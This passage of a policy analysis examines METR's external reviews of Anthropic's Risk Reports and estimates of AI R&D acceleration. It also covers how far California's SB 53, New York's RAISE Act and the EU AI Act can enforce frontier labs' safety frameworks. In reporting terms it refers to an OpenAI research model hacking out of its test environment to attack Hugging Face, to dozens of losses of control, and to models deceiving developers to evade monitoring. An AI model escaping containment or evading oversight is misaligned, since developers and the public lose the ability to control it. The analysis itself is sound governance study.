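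On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which gave its own estimate of the acceleration. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

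The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

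These figures can't show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, because the company compares current progress with the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much, while the period METR used for comparison may have included an unusually slow stretch. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) nevertheless concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She also points out that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

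In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra shows how it could be consistent with a mere doubling of progress. Suppose that the rate at which algorithms improve depends equally on researchers' work, L, and on computing power for experiments, K:

rate of improvement ∝ √(L × K)

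If K stays the same, researchers must get r² times as much done for algorithms to improve r times as fast. Training also needs computing power, and AI doesn't speed up its growth, so algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress. That requires researchers to get four to nine times as much done, and perhaps ten times as much once they have used up the easier ideas. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain.

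### What METR could publish

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the other data, which included measurements from pretraining and RL, the computing power used for each, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models.

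METR had much less material for its October review of another part of the August report, the section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report.

| METR's work in 2026 | What Anthropic shared | Anthropic's control over publication |
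|---|---|---|
| May: review of the February section on automated research | Survey questions, an internal review, some monitoring results and answers to questions | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| September: test of Mythos 5.1 | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Could edit the text; METR approved the final version |
| October: review of the August section on misalignment | The internal Risk Report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
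| November: review and assessment of automated research | The private Risk Report, extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information, and did |

METR therefore had the most access in November, but it could share little of what it learned. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them, but the public had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which anyone would need in order to forecast whether it will continue.

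Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder whom Brinsa identifies as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Avoiding that acceleration is a better reason for redactions than ordinary commercial secrecy. If Anthropic explained exactly how it had doubled its pace, other companies could do the same, leaving less time for safety work to catch up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose mattered more.

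Secrecy is a weaker reason for leaving out the sentence about plausibly exceeding a factor of two. Competitors wouldn't have learned how to do anything from it, and it became public in November, presumably with Anthropic's permission.

Anthropic also allows itself to redact a Risk Report to comply with the law, to keep dangerous information from criminals and to protect people's privacy. For its 2025 pilot, Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether each removal was appropriate. This is a sensible check on secrecy, because METR could object to a removal without revealing the removed text. In its May review, by contrast, METR gave no opinion on whether Anthropic should have published more of the evidence behind its conclusions.

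### When Anthropic must get an outside review

Anthropic must get a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the report is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with Anthropic. The chief executive, the RSO, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. Since April the LTBT has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report, but The Next Web reported that it had not asked for one in August.

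The difference between 1.97 and 2 therefore matters in practice. If Anthropic had concluded that its July models were over the threshold, a significantly redacted report would have required a full review. It concluded that they weren't, so METR's reviews appear to have been voluntary. This is a weakness in the rule, because Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, which is one of the questions where an outside opinion is most useful.

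Reviewers also have to work with the thresholds the company sets, even if they criticise them. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people make them, according to The Next Web. Since May it has covered only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic said in August that its models might give significant help but didn't meet the new threshold.

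For a full review, Anthropic promises to choose people who know how to test for dangerous abilities and how such tests can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals involved, including their managers, may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals also may not have a family member, partner or housemate who works there. Anthropic consults the board about its choice and needs the LTBT's approval.

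The standard for outside review is that reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. Different reviewers can take different sections, as long as someone covers each one. They can't publish confidential information, but are otherwise free to criticise the report, the redactions and how Anthropic treats them. The May and October reviews didn't meet this standard, because Anthropic could have vetoed either of them entirely. The November terms came closer.

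### Does the review come in time?

Suppose the chief executive and the RSO approve a Risk Report on 1 June and send it to the board and the LTBT the same day. Anthropic has until 8 June to give it to the reviewers, whom it asks to publish their comments within 30 days, or by 8 July. The public would then read the review more than five weeks after the approval, and the models in the report might have been in use for months. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board and the LTBT consider the report, but it hasn't promised this.

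METR's reviews have taken longer. For the February report, Anthropic shared its extra evidence on 6 March, and METR published its review nine weeks later, on 8 May. By then selected organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review didn't cover. METR published its verdict on automated research in the August report nearly twelve weeks after the report came out. Its verdict on the models applied to a date sixteen weeks before METR published, and Anthropic had released more models in the meantime.

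But METR did test Mythos 5.1 before its release, and METR's *Updates* also lists a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Tests like these are quicker than METR's reviews but give it less time to question Anthropic's reasoning. Deep reviews have so far come too late to affect the decisions they examine, although they can improve later ones.

Employee-like access could shorten the delay, because an evaluator who already knows the data can comment on a draft before the executives approve it. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback at that stage. It could also promise not to approve a report on its most capable models until METR or another evaluator had responded in writing.

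### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

METR's work with Google and Meta is much less extensive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that both companies joined in early 2026, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. METR studied whether AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them. It tested internal models whose reasoning it could read, looked at non-public evidence, and wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over its conclusions.

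METR thanked the four companies for allowing more access and editorial independence than earlier evaluations had. A joint exercise also lets outsiders compare companies using similar evidence. But this one was a pilot, and neither Google DeepMind nor Meta appears to have promised to repeat it or to let outsiders publish reviews of its risk assessments.

OpenAI has used METR more often, usually for specific questions. Besides the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR recommended improvements to OpenAI's experiments on the dangers of its open-weight models, gpt-oss. It later published the recommendations with OpenAI's response. Sato, a METR employee, listed the redactions in METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. They included details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and none affected METR's conclusions. These redactions were much lighter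 than Anthropic's in November, but METR had also seen less.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) ask independent experts for an opinion before it makes a recommendation. This timing is better than Anthropic's because the advice can still affect a release. But the SAG doesn't have to ask, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have let any outsider publish a review of one of its Safeguards Reports.

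### Who pays, and who can withdraw access

Anthropic didn't pay METR for the November assessment, though it let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It doesn't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could survive financially without any one company's goodwill.

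Outside reviewers can replace money more easily than access. METR couldn't have done the assessment without Anthropic's data, and Anthropic could end the arrangement or refuse particular requests. UK AISI's exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 before its release shows that even a government body can lose access. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its policy, which rules out, for example, teams whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely" on continuing to work with Anthropic and similar companies. METR easily passes this test on revenue, but much of its reputation comes from seeing things that other researchers can't. The best evidence that this reliance on access hasn't made METR timid is that it criticised Anthropic in both May and November.

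Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Having several evaluators makes it harder for a company to silence criticism by dropping one. It also gives the company more chances to find a lenient one, so the LTBT's power to approve reviewers is important.

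### Has anyone audited the procedures?

Anthropic promises to have an outside party review, about once a year, whether it followed the main procedures in its scaling policy. It doesn't promise to publish the results, and it doesn't appear to have published any. The review is supposed to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time and showed them to 200 employees without having to judge whether the reports were right.

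METR doesn't fill this gap. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR never meant to claim it had audited anything. Its reviews of the August report cover misalignment and automated research, not biological weapons, so they leave out the eleven-month failure of the biological filters on Anthropic's feedback platforms. A review of the February report's section on those weapons would probably have missed the failure too, because Anthropic didn't know about it yet and reviewers who rely on a company's account can't easily find what the company has overlooked. To find it, someone would have had to inspect the platforms directly.

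In September the leading companies pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The same month, Cotra (2026) warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing and verification was premature. She argued that companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. She is probably right about that risk, but an auditor could already check whether Anthropic's filters are running on every platform that needs them, because that check doesn't depend on unsettled science.

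## Which parts of the frameworks can the law enforce?

An outside reviewer can report that a company broke its own rules, but only a court or a regulator can penalise it, and neither can do so merely because the company broke a published promise. A promise gains legal force if a statute requires the company to keep it, if the company misleads people about whether it is keeping it, or if the company writes it into an agreement with the state, as OpenAI did when it restructured in 2025.

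California, New York and the European Union all have laws on frontier models. This table compares their main terms.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Nearly the same companies | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
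| What the company publishes | Its framework, and a report with each new model | Its framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries, where necessary; fuller versions go to the EU's AI Office |
| Must it follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the Code |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
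| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

### California's duty to follow a framework

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The law took effect at the start of 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a model can cross it without new pretraining.

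SB 53 requires a framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security for unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The law doesn't set the thresholds or choose the safeguards. A company that promises in its framework to delay a release until certain tests are complete must delay it, but one that promises only to consider a delay can go ahead after considering it briefly.

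With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't request the summaries sent to the office, but officials may learn from them about a powerful internal model well before its release.

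The company can still weaken its framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. The law also doesn't specify which version binds the company until the new one is published.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The law gives that office no specific power to block a release or halt a training run. It bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

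*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), explains this light approach. AI changes so quickly that early rules may be bad, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws, so it lets companies design their own precautions and lets the state check what they claim. A modest framework is acceptable for that purpose as long as the company reports on it honestly.

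### Why the Hugging Face attack wasn't reportable

SB 53's reporting rules failed their first big test. In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California did not consider OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face serious enough to trigger the rules.

The reason lies in the law's definitions. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A company must report harm from such a catastrophe. It must also report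 theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model if the event kills or injures someone. Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, and there is no sign that the damage came close to $1 billion.

The law has one category of reportable incident that doesn't require harm. A company must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to produce such deception. A critic could argue that the attack belonged in this category because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could reply that breaking out through a software flaw isn't deceiving anyone, and whether the risk had "materially increased" is also open to dispute.

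The definition might also exclude a cyberattack by a criminal gang that used a model as a tool, even if the attack caused several billion dollars in damage. The clause on cyberattacks covers a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and the gang would be overseeing the model. This gap is odd, since all three leading developers treat help for human hackers as a serious danger.

Pho notes that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

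### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law after amendments she negotiated. But it gives developers much less time to report an incident, and it creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The Act takes effect in January 2027, so it didn't apply to decisions companies made in 2026. Illinois has a similar framework, according to Ziosi.

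The EU's law is stricter in several ways. Its computing threshold is a tenth of California's, so it covers smaller models. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which could be before training ends. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal, while SB 53 grants no comparable power.

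The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet the Act's requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, carry it out and give the AI Office a report on each covered model.

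The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, even those with fewer than 50 casualties. But it isn't clear that the deadline applied to the Hugging Face attack, because the Act regulates models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to sell the research model behind most of the attack. By early December, the Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months, and it doesn't appear to have fined any frontier developer.

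### The example of OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The company describes the document as its framework under California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains in use alongside it.

The legal document covers "systemic" risks, OpenAI's term for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks. OpenAI defines them as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from its most advanced models, including risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

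OpenAI's definition differs slightly from California's. An accident that killed 30 people and seriously injured 40 would exceed California's threshold of 50 people killed or seriously injured, but not OpenAI's, which counts only deaths. This probably makes no legal difference, because OpenAI also promises to cover everything that California counts as catastrophic. OpenAI's definition also includes help for human hackers, which California's may not.

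The two documents overlap, but some of the most important promises appear in only one of them:

| Subject | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and biological weapons | Tiers 2 and 3, in nearly the same words as High and Critical | High and Critical thresholds |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | No threshold, but some safeguards against misaligned models |
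| Harmful manipulation | A category without defined tiers | None |
| Release | Only if the remaining risk is acceptable | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Models in training | No specific rule for a dangerous model | Security controls at High; safeguards and a possible halt at Critical |
| Material changes | Published with reasons within 30 days | No such legal deadline |

The most important difference is in training, where the legal document has no equivalent of the rule to "halt further development". Tier 3 for hacking describes the same ability that led OpenAI to rate Astra Critical, but the document sets no particular consequence for reaching it. Its risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around oversight. OpenAI does write that it may approve a model for continued development if the remaining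 risk is acceptable. This implies that it could refuse, but it is much vaguer than the halt rule.

No court has decided whether OpenAI would violate SB 53 by ignoring the halt rule. OpenAI could argue that it wouldn't, because the rule isn't in the framework it named for SB 53. California could reply that the Preparedness Framework also counts as a framework under the law, which covers any documented protocol for managing catastrophic risk, and that OpenAI itself says the two documents together describe its practices.

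OpenAI would have had a harder time making this argument in February, when the Midas Project accused it of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. The separate legal document didn't exist yet, and the Midas Project based its accusation on the Preparedness Framework.

The ban on false statements gives the older document some legal force in any case. OpenAI could be liable if it misled the public about whether it follows the halt rule, because such a claim would be a statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. But the ban wouldn't stop OpenAI from openly abandoning the rule.

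The public also can't read everything OpenAI has promised in Europe. OpenAI has published only a summary of its EU framework, and the AI Office may hold a more specific version. European officials are therefore the only people outside OpenAI who can fully check whether it keeps those promises.

### The White House accord

The US has no federal law like SB 53. Instead, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.

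On 3 December the White House announced a voluntary accord in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Auditors can't measure the companies against those standards until they are written.

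A company that misses a deadline will face embarrassment but no fine under the accord. The government can put pressure on it in other ways, as it did with Anthropic over Claude Fable 5 in June, though the reason in that case was not a broken promise. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could also face an ordinary lawsuit for deceiving the public.

California Governor Gavin Newsom says the federal government is letting "the fox guard the henhouse". His administration released its own recommendations in November, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that they would require baseline safety standards and independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also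 let California order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

These powers would cover training runs, which SB 53 leaves almost entirely to the companies. The powers require new legislation, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January. In the meantime, Newsom planned an executive order so that state agencies could start preparing, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*. Congress could still undo much of this, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

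### California's suit against OpenAI

California's first major safety lawsuit against a frontier developer relies on much older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says his office was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

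The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring it of strict control and constant oversight while running dangerous models in a flawed test environment. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a whole community shares, and Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments could put anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk.

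The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. The gap could matter to the deception claim, though OpenAI may have had defensible reasons for not publishing minor incidents.

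An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents. But whether OpenAI's own assurances were misleading, as the suit alleges, depends on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time.

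Bonta is asking the court to order the defendants to end the alleged practices, remove the danger, give up any profits from the practices, and pay restitution. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial amount for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person who received a misleading statement. A million such people would raise the maximum to $5 billion.

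A court order requiring OpenAI to isolate and monitor its test environments could matter more than the money, because OpenAI couldn't amend the order as it can either of its frameworks. The suit may take years, and the allegations are still unproven.

Four advocacy groups had filed a separate suit on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, under the same Unfair Competition Law. The groups want to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property through the conduct they complain about.

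Much of the groups' evidence comes from the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

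### Do companies promise less when promises are enforceable?

Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking a strict promise but not for replacing it with a vague one. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to promise as little as it can while still covering the ten required subjects. Lawsuits that quote a company's warnings also make it risky to be frank.

OpenAI's two documents are consistent with this worry, because the framework it wrote to comply with the law leaves out its strictest rule. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, and less than two months after SB 53 took effect, it dropped its promise to pause. But people at Anthropic had argued for that change before the law existed, so the timing is only weak evidence that the law caused it.

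California's small penalties are another reason for doubt. Suppose a new model would earn $50 million a week and the company needs two more weeks to finish a test that its framework requires. Waiting would cost $100 million in lost sales, while releasing the model early would cost at most $1 million if the state counts one violation. A fine that small does little to make the company keep its promise or to discourage it from making one. By contrast, the EU can fine a company 3% of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, that is $600 million, which would make waiting the cheaper choice.

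Legal duties have also added to what companies promise. OpenAI's legal document covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, two of the four risks that the EU Code specifies. The Preparedness Framework has thresholds for neither. The legal document also counts much smaller disasters as severe than the Preparedness Framework does. OpenAI must now publicly explain any material change to the legal document, whereas a company acting voluntarily could weaken a promise in a footnote. The Midas Project could not have made its September complaint about missing risk tiers if OpenAI had never published the tiers.

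OpenAI's position has changed too. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) urged California to avoid duplicating or contradicting the EU's rules, and it opposed SB 53. A year later, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company wanted SB 53 amended to "expand safeguards". OpenAI may have been trying partly to repair its reputation, but a company that already pays for monitoring and isolation also gains if the law makes its rivals pay for them.

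The law can best avoid discouraging promises by setting its own minimum standards. Companies could then be vague only about commitments that go beyond the minimum. The EU Code does some of this by listing what a risk assessment must include, and California's November recommendations would do more. Until such standards exist in the US, California can hold OpenAI to what its framework says about releases far more easily than to its promise to halt development of a Critical model.
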